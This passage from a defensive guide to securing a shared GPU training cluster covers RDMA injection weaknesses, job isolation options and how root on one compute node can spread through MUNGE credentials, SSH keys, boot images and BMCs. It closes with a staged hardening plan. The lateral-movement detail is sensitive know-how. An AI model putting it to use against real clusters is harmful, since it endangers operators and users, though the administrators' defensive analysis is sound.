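Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues carried out such attacks on InfiniBand and RoCE (RDMA over Ethernet) in *ReDMArk* (2021). They found the existing protections insufficient against attackers both inside the network and on ordinary machines. Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses and six kinds of attack alongside their test code. *Bedrock*, a later project on defenses by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, summarizes the results with figures for cards from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and Broadcom.

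| Assumption | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict a memory key | Some cards raise the key by a fixed amount each time, and others use little randomness |
| Keys for one protection domain reveal nothing about another's | One generator supplies the keys for all domains |
| Nobody can predict a queue pair number | Cards assign the numbers in sequence |
| Sequence numbers keep out false packets | A Mellanox card could try every value in 10 seconds and a Broadcom card in 23 |
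| Programs keep their clients apart | Many programs put all their clients in one protection domain |

The sequence number is too short to serve as a secret. It has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values. At the Mellanox card's rate, trying every value of a 64-bit number would take

10 seconds × 2<sup>40</sup> ≈ 350,000 years.

Other attacks only disrupted service. One or two hostile nodes could cut normal clients' read speed to between an eighth and a tenth of its usual rate.

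An attacker needs root on some machine in the network to forge a packet that appears to come from another node. An ordinary account was enough for some of the other attacks, such as using up a card's queue pairs.

Programs could reduce the risk by using memory windows, which limit access to a single queue pair. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows.

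### Later research and vendor changes

In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tested 31 cards of five models, including newer ones. All of them still numbered queue pairs in sequence, starting from a similar low value after each reboot.

They also found that an attacker on the same node as the victim could, without root, insert packets into any RDMA connection on the shared network card, even one that belonged to the kernel. The packets contain the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, so the receiving card couldn't tell the two users apart. Adding the sender's number would take only four bytes per packet, but would require changing the InfiniBand standard.

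A second flaw let an ordinary user anywhere on the network send false disconnect requests. The connection manager was supposed to recognize genuine requests by a secret key, but its keys were easy to predict.

NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features History* lists "QKEY Mitigation in Kernel" as a later driver change. A Q_Key is a value that network cards check on packets sent outside a fixed connection. The change probably stops ordinary users from choosing values reserved for system services, which would block these false requests. It wouldn't add the sender's number to packets, so an updated driver doesn't make it safe for two users to share a card.

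Linux can limit how many RDMA connections and memory regions each job may use, through the same control groups that limit its memory. Without these limits, one user can prevent everyone else on the node from opening RDMA connections. Taranov and colleagues say few administrators know the limits exist.

### Comparing the ways to separate jobs

Unlike NCCL's pre-shared key and encrypted MPI, the measures below don't require the program's cooperation. "Outside the job" means on a node that isn't running any part of the job.

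| Measure | Another user's ordinary account | Root on a node outside the job | Measured cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based firewall | Blocked for TCP, UDP and most RDMA programs | Not blocked | About 90% more time for many short connections, nothing noticeable for large transfers | Root on every node |
| Whole-node allocation | Kept off the job's nodes, but can still contact them | Not blocked | No general figure, because the number of idle GPUs depends on the jobs | Slurm's controller and root on the job's nodes |
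| Slingshot network for each job | Blocked for RDMA | Blocked only if the switches enforce a list that root on a node can't change | Within 1% in speed, and 1.6–3.5% longer to start a job in Kubernetes | Root on the nodes and the switch administrators |
| Filtering outside the host | Blocked, unless on the job's own nodes | Blocked | Normal RDMA speed in one research system, plus the price of the hardware | The network administrators and the service that reports where jobs run |
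| IPsec encryption | Not blocked | Can't read the traffic or pose as one of the job's nodes | About two-thirds of the speed in a software test at 10 Gbps | Root on both nodes and whoever distributes the keys |

### Giving each user whole nodes

The simplest way to stop two users from sharing a network card is to keep them off the same node. Slurm can reserve a node for a single job, but this wastes capacity when someone runs many small jobs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead reserves each node for a single user. If a user's job takes two of a node's eight GPUs, Slurm can give the other six to that user's other jobs but not to anyone else's.

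Suppose 40 users each run one job on one GPU. The number of idle GPUs is then

40 × 7 = 280,

or about 7% of the example cluster's 4,096. A user with eight such jobs wastes nothing, because they all fit on one node. The cost therefore depends mainly on how many people run a single small job, which an administrator can estimate from Slurm's accounting records before changing the policy.

Prout and colleagues give another reason for the policy. When a program uses too much memory and crashes its node, every job on that node fails, but under the policy those jobs all belong to the user who ran the program.

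The site also has to block SSH logins by users without a job on the node, for example with `pam_slurm`. It has to clear GPU memory between users too, because GPUs don't do this themselves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does it in the script that Slurm runs at the end of each job.

Whole-node allocation prevents the attack on a shared network card, but not connections from other nodes. It also makes InfiniBand's partition keys more useful, because when all the processes on a node belong to one user, a partition containing her job's 16 nodes separates it from everyone else's jobs. The site needs software that updates the subnet manager's partition membership lists whenever a job starts or ends.

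Administrators should also turn on the switches' partition checks. Taranov and colleagues found that root on a node could change the node's InfiniBand address for several seconds before the subnet manager corrected it, although people generally believed that only the subnet manager could change it. Root might be able to change the card's partition list similarly. The site should check that InfiniBand's management key, which is meant to protect such settings, is in use.

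### A separate Slingshot network for each job

HPE's Slingshot, the network in many of the largest supercomputers, has a feature designed for separating jobs. Each RDMA packet contains a Virtual Network Identifier (VNI), a number from 0 to 65535. If the researcher's 16-node job ran on a Slingshot cluster, Slurm would isolate it like this:

1. Slurm reserves a VNI for the job, say 2107.
2. On each of the 16 nodes, slurmd creates an access rule in the network card's driver, which HPE calls a CXI service. The rule permits UID 20417 to use VNI 2107.
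3. When a rank opens an RDMA endpoint, the driver gets the rank's UID from the kernel and looks for a matching rule.
4. The card marks all packets from that endpoint with VNI 2107. The receiving card delivers them only to an endpoint with the same VNI.
5. When the job ends, slurmd deletes the rules, and Slurm can give the number to another job.

The driver checks the UID only in step 3, so the check doesn't slow down data transfer. The switches can also drop a packet unless both cards are allowed to use its VNI, but an administrator has to turn this on.

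The Flux scheduler's documentation, *Slingshot Interconnect*, explains that programs without their own VNI use two shared ones by default, 1 and 10, through which other users could insert messages. HPE recommends turning off this default access, and according to Mochi's *HPE Slingshot (CXI) network considerations*, most systems have done so. Where it remains on, a job whose VNI setup failed may run normally but without isolation. If several Slurm clusters share one Slingshot network, HPE's *Example Workflow* requires each to have its own range of VNIs.

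Containers create a further problem because a user can be root inside one and switch to any UID, which the standard driver would accept. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, changed the driver to identify a container by its network namespace, a kernel setting that programs inside the container can't change. They built this for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines.

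In their test on two nodes, RDMA speed and delay stayed within 1% of the results without isolation, which is about the normal variation between runs. The typical wait for a job to start rose by 3.5% when jobs arrived gradually and by 1.6% when 500 arrived at once. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes installing the same system on part of Isambard-AI. The installed version could give each job its own VNI but couldn't let several jobs share one.

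Root on a node can create CXI services, so root on node 212 could create one for VNI 2107. The switches stop this only if their record of which card may use which VNI comes from somewhere root on the node can't reach, and a site should ask HPE where its system gets that record. An attacker with a stolen MUNGE key might be able to do the same without root, since slurmd creates these services and accepts credentials forged with the key.

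VNIs apply only to RDMA. A TCPStore on the same cluster remains open to other users over ordinary TCP, so the site still needs the user-based firewall or something similar.

NVLink traffic between nodes needs to be restricted separately. On NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, a service named IMEX lets GPUs in different nodes use each other's memory. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* says an administrator can run IMEX for the whole system or separately for each job. Running it separately for each job is the better choice on a shared cluster. Since Slurm 25.11, a job can also request a separate IMEX channel for each group of its nodes, according to Auble and Wickberg.

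### Filtering outside the host's control

A check meant to stop root on a compute node has to run somewhere root can't change it, such as on the switch. Xing and colleagues wrote a program for programmable switches that records which physical port each node's address belongs to. If root on node 212 sends a packet with node 37's address as the source, the packet arrives through the wrong port and the switch drops it. The switch can also check whether a request may access a particular range of memory, and record requests that the receiving machine's logs would miss.

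When users share a node, the program can't tell them apart by physical port, so it relies on a component in that node's kernel, which root can disable. It supports RoCE but not InfiniBand.

Xing and colleagues report normal RDMA speeds. A switch of the type they used cost $8,695 for 3.2 terabits per second, or $2.70 per gigabit, while a programmable network card cost $13.80 per gigabit, about five times as much. These prices are several years old, but the difference shows why the team preferred to put the checks in switches.

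Other sites may already have network cards with their own processor and operating system, often called data processing units (DPUs). An administrator can configure such a card over a separate management network and prevent the host from changing its settings. For the researcher's job, the card in node 37 would permit traffic only to the job's other 15 nodes, the file server and Slurm's controller. Someone with root access on node 37 could still interfere with those 15 nodes, but couldn't contact the remaining 496 compute nodes.

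The card needs a list of the job's nodes, which should come from the Slurm controller. If the card accepted updates from slurmd on its own node, root there could add any node to the list. Anyone who controls the management network or the controller can still change the filters, so both need stronger protection than a compute node.

### Encrypting the links

IPsec between two machines prevents others on the network from reading or altering the data they exchange, and prevents someone with root on a third node from posing as either machine. In one experiment by Taranov and colleagues, false congestion notices that IPsec would have blocked slowed an RDMA connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s.

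However, IPsec's keys belong to pairs of machines rather than to users, so traffic from two people who share a node uses the same keys. Taranov et al. were able to insert packets into another user's connection with IPsec turned on. A colleague on another node can also connect to the researcher's TCPStore, because IPsec encrypts his connection as well. IPsec can therefore supplement whole-node allocation and the user-based firewall, but it can't replace either.

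With separate keys for every pair, the example cluster's compute nodes would need

512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 sets of keys,

compared with 120 for the researcher's 16 nodes. Creating the keys when a job starts would keep the number manageable, but the service that distributes them would have to be trusted by every node.

The large slowdown in the earlier MPI tests came from encrypting in software. Some newer cards encrypt RoCE traffic in hardware, which leaves the processor free. A site with such cards should measure the slowdown on them before ruling out IPsec.

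Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues propose sRDMA, which adds authentication and optional encryption to RDMA. The two ends agree on a key for each connection, so users on the same node would have different keys. sRDMA requires programmable network cards and a new type of connection, and it may not protect congestion notices. For most clusters today, keeping users on separate nodes and giving each job its own RDMA partition is more practical.

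## What root on one node can reach

The user-based firewall, the file server's port check and MUNGE all depend on nobody misusing root. To work out what someone misusing root on one node could do, an administrator can draw the cluster as a directed graph. Each machine is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that someone who controls A can act on B. The label on the arrow records the secret or claim that makes this possible.

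Some arrows give the intruder root on the second machine, and the intruder can then follow every arrow that starts there. Others allow only limited actions, such as reading files or canceling jobs.

The graph also has to include the system that installs and manages the nodes. Suppose the Slurm controller runs on the example cluster's head node, the machine administrators use to manage the others. The head node supplies the operating system image that compute nodes boot from, and it holds an SSH key that gives root access to each of them.

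### The arrows from node 37

An intruder has become root on compute node 37. The file server uses AUTH_SYS with root squash, and Slurm uses MUNGE.

| Arrow from node 37 to | Secret or claim | What the intruder can do there | Root there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 511 compute nodes | A MUNGE credential that names root or SlurmUser | Start programs under any account | Yes |
| The Slurm controller | The same credential | Submit, change or cancel any job | No |
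| The accounting host | The same credential | Change users' accounts and limits | No |
| The file server | A UID in an NFS request | Read and change any ordinary user's files | No |
| The 2 login nodes | An SSH key read from, or added to, a user's home directory | Log in as that user | No |

The step shown by the first arrow does the most damage, because slurmd on every node acts on a request whose credential names root or SlurmUser. OSG (2022) warned in a notice about an older Slurm flaw that someone with access to the SlurmUser account can run any process as root. Slurm's developers fixed that flaw, but the account still has this power. The intruder can therefore become root on all 512 compute nodes, 99% of the cluster's 517 machines.

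Users' files need no forged credential, because the file server accepts any ordinary user's UID that node 37 claims.

On node 37, root can read the memory of running ranks, including training data, model weights and any encryption keys. With the access shown by the arrows to the other compute nodes, the intruder can do the same to every job on the cluster. Even without that access, the intruder could connect to another job's TCPStore, because root can make node 37 send the user-based firewall false information about who owns the connection.

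### What the intruder doesn't get automatically

The intruder has some influence over the other five machines, but needs a further step to become root on any of them:

- **Login nodes.** A stolen SSH key opens only a user's account, and a second factor may block even that. The intruder also needs a local flaw or an administrator's password.
- **The controller's host.** slurmctld accepts forged requests about jobs, but it doesn't run users' programs on its own host.
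- **The accounting host.** slurmdbd accepts forged requests too, but the database password is in a file that compute nodes can't read.
- **The file server.** NFS requests give access to files and not to a login session, and root squash protects files that belong to root.

Root on one node also cannot reach accounts at other computing centers unless users keep unprotected keys to those accounts in their home directories, as many did in 2020.

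If an administrator's ordinary account has its home directory on the shared file server, an intruder with root on one node can change the files that run when the administrator logs in. The next time the administrator logs in to the head node and becomes root there, the intruder may be able to become root too. Keeping administrators' home directories off the shared file server removes this path.

### Which way the management keys point

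The head node has the private key for root logins over SSH, and the compute nodes have only the matching public key. Root on the head node can therefore log in to any compute node, but root on a compute node has no key for logging in to the head node.

Penguin Computing's *Securing the Cluster* describes this arrangement in ClusterWare, the company's cluster management software. Each head node generates a key pair, and compute nodes download the public keys when they boot. Penguin Solutions' newer *Compute Node Remote Access* describes the same design. Compute nodes also download the public keys of individual administrators. The graph should therefore include administrators' laptops, because the private key on a laptop gives root access to every node that has booted since the administrator registered the matching public key.

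Other systems copy the private key as well. xCAT, an open-source management tool, puts root's private key on every node during installation, so by default any node can log in to any other as root. Nodes still need a password to log in to the management node.

One extra line in the master's list of accepted keys can let root on any compute node log in to the master as root. UMass Boston's *Set up root account*, a guide to building a small cluster, has the master and all nodes share one key pair. It then adds the public key to the master's own list so that compute nodes can start sessions there.

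| Arrangement | Private key on compute nodes? | Machines where root on node 37 is root, by SSH alone |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterWare | No | 1 (node 37 itself) |
| xCAT's default | Yes | 512 |
| UMass Boston's guide | Yes, and the head node accepts it | 513 |

The 513th machine matters more than the others because it runs the controller and supplies every node's operating system.

xCAT has a setting, `sshbetweennodes`, that limits root logins between nodes to chosen groups or turns them off. It doesn't affect service nodes, the intermediate machines that help manage large clusters. xCAT can also divide a cluster into zones, so that a node can log in only to others in its own zone. HPE's *Set up passwordless SSH* lets administrators of its Cray systems turn off the automatic key setup on any or all nodes. Temple University's *Using SSH with Public Key authentication* goes further and disables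 root logins over SSH on compute nodes.

Correct SSH keys don't help if another service on the head node accepts commands without proof of identity. ClusterWare has a login plug-in named `dummy`, meant for early installation, that accepts any password for a known administrator. If a site leaves it on, anyone who can reach the head node's management service needs only an administrator's name to log in.

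### Provisioning images and configuration secrets

Whoever controls the head node can change the boot image and so become root on each compute node the next time that node starts. Compute nodes only read the image, but any secrets in it can give root on a compute node a way to reach the head node.

This attack path can start from an ordinary account. According to Warewulf's *Security*, a user on a node can generally imitate a boot request and download the node's image and overlays, the extra files that the server adds to the image. If the image or overlays contain the MUNGE key, any such user can copy it without becoming root. Warewulf offers several protections, each of which stops different people.

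| Protection | Stops an ordinary user on node 37? | Stops root on node 37? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate virtual network (VLAN) for provisioning | Yes | Only if the switch keeps running nodes off it |
| An asset tag, a secret stored in the node's firmware | Yes | No, because root can read the node's own tag |
| Accepting requests only from privileged ports | Yes, but only for the runtime overlay | No |
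| Secure Boot | No | No |

Secure Boot ensures that a node boots only a kernel from the Linux distributor, so it helps against a tampered kernel but doesn't hide the contents of the image.

Warewulf 4.7.0 adds TLS to the provisioning server (*v4.7.0 Release Notes*). Encryption prevents other machines from copying secrets in transit, but by itself doesn't identify the node making the request. The release can also serve extra files through a new address, `/files/`, which has its own privileged-port setting. Administrators who have already turned on the general privileged-port setting need to check this one separately.

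It is hard to do much better, because a machine that boots over the network starts with no secret to prove its identity. The *Security Overview* of OpenStack's service for managing physical servers notes that TFTP, a common protocol for boot files, has no per-user access control. It also says there is no generic and safe way to give the node credentials for HTTP.

A site can reduce the danger by keeping secrets out of the image and delivering them after the node has booted and authenticated itself. The MUNGE key must still be on the node, so root there can read it, but ordinary users can't get it from the provisioning server.

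By default, xCAT puts the hash of the compute nodes' root password in the image or installation files. Anyone who downloads the hash can test guesses on another computer without limit, and a password found this way also works on the head node if the site uses the same one there. With the `secureroot` setting, xCAT leaves the hash out of those files and provides it only on request, under stricter access control.

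### Baseboard management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can restart the server and show its console even when the operating system isn't running. Someone who controls a node's BMC can usually become root by booting the node into an operating system of their choice.

The head node normally holds the keys or passwords for all the BMCs. HPE's *Enable passwordless connections to liquid cooled node BMCs* has the administrator copy the public key of a management node's root account to each of these BMCs, so one private key can be used to log in to all of them. As with SSH to the nodes, the BMCs receive no credential for logging in to the management node.

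Root on a node can also reach that node's own baseboard management controller (BMC). OpenStack warns that if IPMI, an older management protocol, is enabled, a server's local administrator can in most cases change the BMC's settings without credentials. Someone with root on node 37 could therefore create a lasting account on that node's BMC.

An intruder with root on one node can reach other nodes through their baseboard management controllers (BMCs) if all the BMCs share a password that the intruder can learn, or if the management network lets one BMC connect to another that accepts commands without proper authentication. OpenStack recommends using a different password for each machine, isolating the management network, and blocking access to the BMC from the server's own operating system.

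An intruder who changed node 37's BIOS settings or firmware could return after the site had reinstalled the node, because OpenStack's service erases a server's disks between users but doesn't reset its BIOS settings or reinstall its firmware. The site should check the firmware and the list of BMC accounts before it gives the node new keys.

### How a job can become root

Slurm runs a job under the UID of the user who submitted it, so the job starts without administrative rights. It can gain them if a flaw lets it influence the kernel or a program that runs as root.

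Containers can give a user an opportunity to gain root on a node. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, but on a GPU cluster the program also needs access to the node's GPU drivers. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access through a helper program that runs as root on the node while the container starts. Because users supply their own containers, the helper has to handle files and settings that a hostile user may have prepared.

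A recent example is CVE-2026-24260, dated 1 July 2026 in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, and an attacker could change it in between. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, an attacker with few privileges might run code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10 and considers it difficult to exploit. It affects versions up to 1.19.0, and 1.19.1 fixes it. Red Hat offers no other satisfactory remedy.

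In 2025, the security company Wiz found a flaw in the same toolkit that was easier to exploit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the helper accepted settings from the container, which let the container's creator become root on the host. Because the attack arrives inside the container, giving compute nodes only private addresses doesn't protect them from it.

Many HPC centers use container systems such as Apptainer, which let users run containers without administrative rights. Prout and colleagues chose Apptainer for its features and wide adoption, and have users build containers on their own computers to avoid giving them administrative rights on the cluster. But every container still shares the node's kernel.

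Kernel flaws are another route to root. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities had become public since the start of 2026, according to the security company Depthfirst. Most wouldn't give a user root, but Depthfirst also found that major Linux distributors were well behind in adding fixes to the versions they support.

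Wiz and the experts cited by Cybernews recommend virtual machines for untrusted programs, because each virtual machine has its own kernel. Operators of a training cluster would first have to test whether its GPUs and RDMA network cards still work at full speed inside a virtual machine.

### How the risk grows with the number of copies

If each of *n* machines has a chance *p* of root compromise in a year, and the machines fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is

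1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With the same invented 0.1% for *p* that gave about 40% for the MUNGE key, the results for different secrets are:

| Secret | Machines that hold it | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Head node's private SSH key, kept only there | 1 | 0.1% |
| Slurm's signing key for JSON Web Tokens | 2 | 0.2% |
| NCCL pre-shared key, if a 16-node job ran all year | 16 | 1.6% |
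| Root's private SSH key, copied to every compute node | 513 | 40% |
| MUNGE key | 516 | 1 − 0.999<sup>516</sup> ≈ 40% |

Time matters as well. A pre-shared key for a five-day job has only about a 0.02% chance of exposure while it is in use. For a MUNGE key that stays in use for five years, the chance is

1 − 0.999<sup>516 × 5</sup> ≈ 92%.

It is unrealistic to assume that compute nodes are compromised independently, because they boot from the same image and share its flaws. An attacker who steals one administrator's key can also log in to all of them at once.

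At the opposite extreme, either all the hosts are compromised together or none are. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then 0.1%, the same as for a single host. The average number of compromised hosts per year is the same in both cases, 516 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5. However, independent failures would affect at least one host in about two years out of five, and usually only one, while fully linked failures would affect all 516 about once in 1,000 years on average.

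In a real cluster, an intruder may compromise a single host or exploit a flaw that gives them every host. Giving each host its own key would help greatly in the first case, but much less in the second, because the intruder would already control every host.

### The case for trusting root on every node

The best reason to treat root on every compute node as equally trusted is that identical nodes share the same flaws. A user who becomes root on one node through a flaw can submit more jobs and use the same flaw wherever Slurm places them. Barriers between the nodes would slow her down but might not stop her. The same few administrators also have root on every node, so giving each node separate secrets wouldn't reduce their power.

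Equal trust has practical benefits too. The parallel file system IBM Storage Scale has a mode in which every node can run commands on every other node without a password. According to IBM's *adminMode configuration attribute*, the file system can then recover missing or corrupted configuration files automatically in almost all circumstances. Administrators of a cluster with one shared key also have fewer secrets to keep track of, and they can spend the time they save on installing updates that prevent users from becoming root.

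For a single research group with identical nodes and prompt updates, this is a sound argument. It has several limits on a larger cluster.

Someone with root on a node is not always an administrator, because a container flaw can give root to any user or to someone who has stolen a user's password. Updating the nodes fixes the flaw, but a MUNGE key copied before the update keeps working until the site replaces it.

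Exploiting a flaw on 512 nodes also leaves more evidence, because the intruder has to run jobs on them and Slurm records those jobs. A forged request sent straight to slurmd may leave no such record.

Compute nodes aren't always identical. Some may belong to a department that has its own administrators, and others may be out for repair or waiting for an update. If a site takes two weeks to update its nodes, the last one can expose the whole cluster until it is updated.

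The argument also applies only to machines that run the same software and accept the same jobs. The head node, accounting host and file server run no users' jobs, so a container flaw on the compute nodes doesn't affect them. Even a site that trusts all its compute nodes equally has no reason to let them log in to the head node as root.

IBM offers a mode that allows root access between all nodes, which it describes as that mode's major disadvantage, and a central mode in which only some nodes issue commands. In *mmdsh rest api command*, Daniels (2025), an IBM engineer, agreed with another member of a users' mailing list that central management had become the more common choice.

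### The graph after each change

The table repeats the calculation for the main changes available to the example cluster. Each row applies only the changes listed in it. The intruder starts as root on node 37, which is running part of the researcher's 16-node job.

| Change | Compute nodes where the intruder can become root | Files within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | Every user's |
| New MUNGE key, auth/slurm or TLS for Slurm | 512 | Every user's |
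| Mutual TLS for NFS | 512 | Every user's |
| User-based firewall, whole-node allocation and `pam_slurm_adopt` | 512 | Every user's |
| Kerberos for all shared files | 512 | Those of users with a ticket on any compute node |
| Filtering outside the host | 512, by way of the controller | Every user's |
| Four Slurm clusters of 128 compute nodes, each with its own key | 128 | Every user's |
| Four Slurm clusters and Kerberos | 128 | Those of users with a ticket on the 128 nodes |

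Most of these changes protect against attackers who don't have root on an enrolled node. For example, TLS prevents eavesdropping, and `pam_slurm_adopt` restricts ordinary users. The changes can still make it harder for an intruder to reach node 37.

Kerberos protects less than it would if node 37 were the only compromised machine, because the intruder can use forged Slurm credentials to become root on the other compute nodes and collect tickets there. If the site uses Auks, the intruder might also submit a job in the chemist's name and receive her stored ticket with it.

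Filtering outside the host blocks direct connections from node 37 to the 496 compute nodes outside the job. But node 37 must still be able to contact the controller, which would accept a forged request to start a job on node 212. Configuring Slurm to refuse jobs from root wouldn't protect node 212, because a job under any other account could carry the stolen key there and use it on the node's own slurmd. The filter is still useful because it forces the intruder to go through the controller, where the site can record requests and look for unexpected jobs.

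Removing one arrow may not lower the count if another connects the same machines. On a cluster with xCAT's default settings, deleting root's private key from the compute nodes leaves the count at 512 because the Slurm arrows remain. Splitting Slurm into four clusters would also leave it at 512 if every node still had that private key. The site has to do both to reduce the count to 128.

Of these changes, only separate Slurm clusters reduce the number of machines that root on one node can reach, because SchedMD requires all hosts in one cluster to share a key. Each cluster needs its own controller, and a job can't span two clusters, so the largest possible job in the example falls from 512 nodes to 128. A site with one confidential project could instead give that project 16 nodes with their own controller, key and file server. Root on any of the other 496 nodes couldn't then use Slurm or NFS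 to reach the project, but the project's GPUs would be idle whenever it had no work.

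## Ordering the changes and testing each one

It is better to start with access that any ordinary account can use, because hundreds of people have such an account. Access that requires a machine on the private network comes next, followed by access that requires root on a node. Only separate Slurm clusters limit how many machines root on one compute node can reach, but they need new hosts, so a site that started with them could leave easier routes open for months.

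Dependencies and downtime change this order in places. For example, a new Slurm key gives little protection while any user can download it with the boot image, so the site has to clean up the image first.

### The sequence for the example cluster

| Step | Change | When | Whose access it removes | When the site can easily go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update MUNGE, Slurm, kernels and the container toolkit | While jobs run | Ordinary users who exploit known flaws | Until a new major version of Slurm starts |
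| 2 | Take keys out of the boot image and off hosts that don't need them | While jobs run | Ordinary users who download the image | Until the site deletes the old image |
| 3 | Require a second factor at login, and allow SSH to compute nodes only during a job | While jobs run | Thieves with a user's SSH key | Any time, from a console |
| 4 | List the 514 NFS clients individually and check ports in every NFS version | While jobs run | Ordinary users who contact the file server directly, and machines without a permitted address | Any time |
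| 5 | Install the user-based firewall and give each user whole nodes | While jobs run | Other users' accounts | Any time, node by node |
| 6 | Require mutual TLS for NFS | While jobs run | Machines without a certificate | Any time, by making certificates optional again |
| 7 | Move to auth/slurm with `slurm.jwks` | During a drain | Anyone with an old copy of the MUNGE key | Until jobs start again |
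| 8 | Turn on TLS for Slurm | During the same drain | Anyone who can watch the network | Until jobs start again |
| 9 | Give NCCL jobs a pre-shared key | With new software, job by job | Processes outside the job, over TCP | Any time |
| 10 | Give a confidential project its own Slurm cluster, file server and Kerberos | With new hosts and a drain of 16 nodes | Root on the other 496 compute nodes | Until the site deletes the project's old files |
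| 11 | Require Kerberos for other private directories | With new servers | Root on nodes without the user's ticket | Any time, by accepting AUTH_SYS again |
| 12 | Separate RDMA traffic by job and filter traffic outside the host | With new software and hardware | Other users over RDMA, and most direct connections from root on other nodes | While the filters only record traffic |

### Changes while jobs are running

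The first six steps cost little computing time because the administrator can change each node when its current job ends. If a node takes 10 minutes to restart, one pass over the cluster costs

512 nodes × 8 GPUs × 1/6 hour ≈ 683 GPU-hours,

less than 1% of the 98,304 GPU-hours that a full drain might cost.

For step 1, a maintenance release of Slurm 26.05 is a sensible choice. Garey (2026) announced that version on 26 May, and SchedMD's 18 months of support should last until about November 2027. Jacobsen scheduled 26.11 for November 2026, but a site that plans to use TLS has reason to wait for that version's first fixes, because SchedMD had early problems with the certificate manager. Before any major upgrade, the administrator should copy the controller's saved state and the accounting database, because an older version of Slurm can't read data that a newer one has written.

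Slurm's `block_null_hash` setting also makes it refuse credentials without the message hash that prevents reuse. SchedMD warns administrators not to turn it on until every daemon runs at least version 20.11.9 or 21.08.8 and all jobs from before that upgrade have ended. Every supported version is newer than those, so most sites can turn it on now.

A mistake in step 3 can lock administrators out of the nodes. They should try the login rules on a few nodes first and keep a root session and the BMC console open.

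The user-based firewall needs its identity service, ident2, on every node before any node enforces the rules. Otherwise the first nodes to enforce them would reject legitimate connections from nodes that can't yet answer queries.

In step 6, the Linux file server's permissive default is useful for a short time because it lets each node change over when its job ends. Once every connection in the server's log uses mutual TLS, the administrator makes client certificates compulsory, which is when the step first removes any access.

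### One drain for Slurm

The move to auth/slurm requires a drain. TLS changes how all of Slurm's programs connect, so it is safest to turn it on during the same drain, which also avoids a second one.

The administrator should still make the two changes one at a time, so that an error has only one likely cause. After switching to auth/slurm, the administrator should confirm that a test job starts on at least two nodes. The administrator then turns on TLS and repeats the test with `srun` and PMIx, the combination that failed at Manitoba.

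The site can easily go back to MUNGE until it reopens the queue. After that, it would have to drain the queue again. The administrator should therefore keep munged installed and prepare a new MUNGE key, because reusing the old key would make any stolen copies work again.

The site should rehearse a key change soon after the drain. Ubuntu's *Key rotation* describes how its Charmed HPC software automates the process. The controller deletes the old key only after every host has the new one, and until then the site can switch back. A host that never updates could presumably keep the old key valid, so an administrator should confirm that the controller has deleted it. Ubuntu's procedure has no such overlap for the JSON Web Token key, so the accounting service's web interface stops working until it receives the new key.

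### Changes that need new systems

NCCL's pre-shared key comes after Slurm's TLS, which protects the key while `srun` delivers it to the ranks.

The site should introduce Kerberos in the confidential project first, because an intruder with root on one node there could collect tickets from at most 16 nodes. Starting there also lets the site learn how to supply tickets to long jobs while few users are affected, before it changes everyone's home directory.

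Filtering outside the host comes last because it is expensive and leaves the path through the Slurm controller open. A site that already owns suitable network cards could do it earlier.

The order is different for a cluster that has no users yet. Steps 7, 8, 10 and 11 cannot make users lose jobs there, so the site should complete them before it opens.

### Comparison with NIST's guidance

In February 2024, NIST published SP 800-223, its guide to HPC security, which it describes as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements." The guide divides a cluster into four zones. In the example cluster, the 2 login nodes are in the access zone, the controller and accounting hosts are in the management zone, the 512 compute nodes are in the computing zone, and the file server is in the storage zone.

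NIST warns that root on a compute node may be equivalent to root on every system, depending on the configuration. It strongly recommends several physical networks, but the example cluster has only one. A separate management network would protect the BMCs and the administrators' logins, but it wouldn't reduce the number of compute nodes an intruder can reach through Slurm, because compute nodes still have to contact the controller.

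The companion publication, SP 800-234, is a security overlay, meaning a standard list of controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST released the final version on 4 May 2026 (NIST, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) started from NIST's moderate baseline, which is for systems where a breach would do serious harm, and adapted 60 controls.

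A year earlier, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, had published a draft with the same number of adapted controls. A site that has to comply should check the final wording, but the draft shows where the overlay and the sequence above may differ:

- **Encryption.** The draft accepts that encrypting internal traffic may be impractical and allows private networks as a substitute. This is reasonable for RDMA traffic between ranks. For Slurm and NFS it is too lenient, because both now support TLS and a private network is the very thing that zero trust tells a site not to rely on.
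- **Machines.** The draft leaves the control on authenticating devices, IA-3, unchanged. An address list is weak evidence for that control, and mutual TLS is much better.
- **Users.** Guo and colleagues require a second factor at entry and again when someone changes identity inside the system. Root on a node can change identity by putting another UID in an NFS request, and no login check will notice.
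- **Jobs.** Users may enter only the nodes that the scheduler assigned to them, which step 3 enforces for SSH. But the draft treats connections between authorized processes on different compute nodes as authorized, without asking whether one user owns both. Step 5 is stricter.

The draft also recommends different tests for each zone, emphasizing performance in the computing zone and authentication in the access zone. Those tests would miss most of the problems in this cluster, because the false claims come from compute nodes.

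### Preparing the tests

Each of the four tests below attempts something that the cluster should refuse. The test passes if the cluster refuses it.

The cluster's owner should authorize the tests in writing, and the security team should know when they will happen. The testers need a test partition of a few nodes, two test accounts (A and B) with separate private groups, and files with invented contents. They shouldn't use real users' accounts or data.

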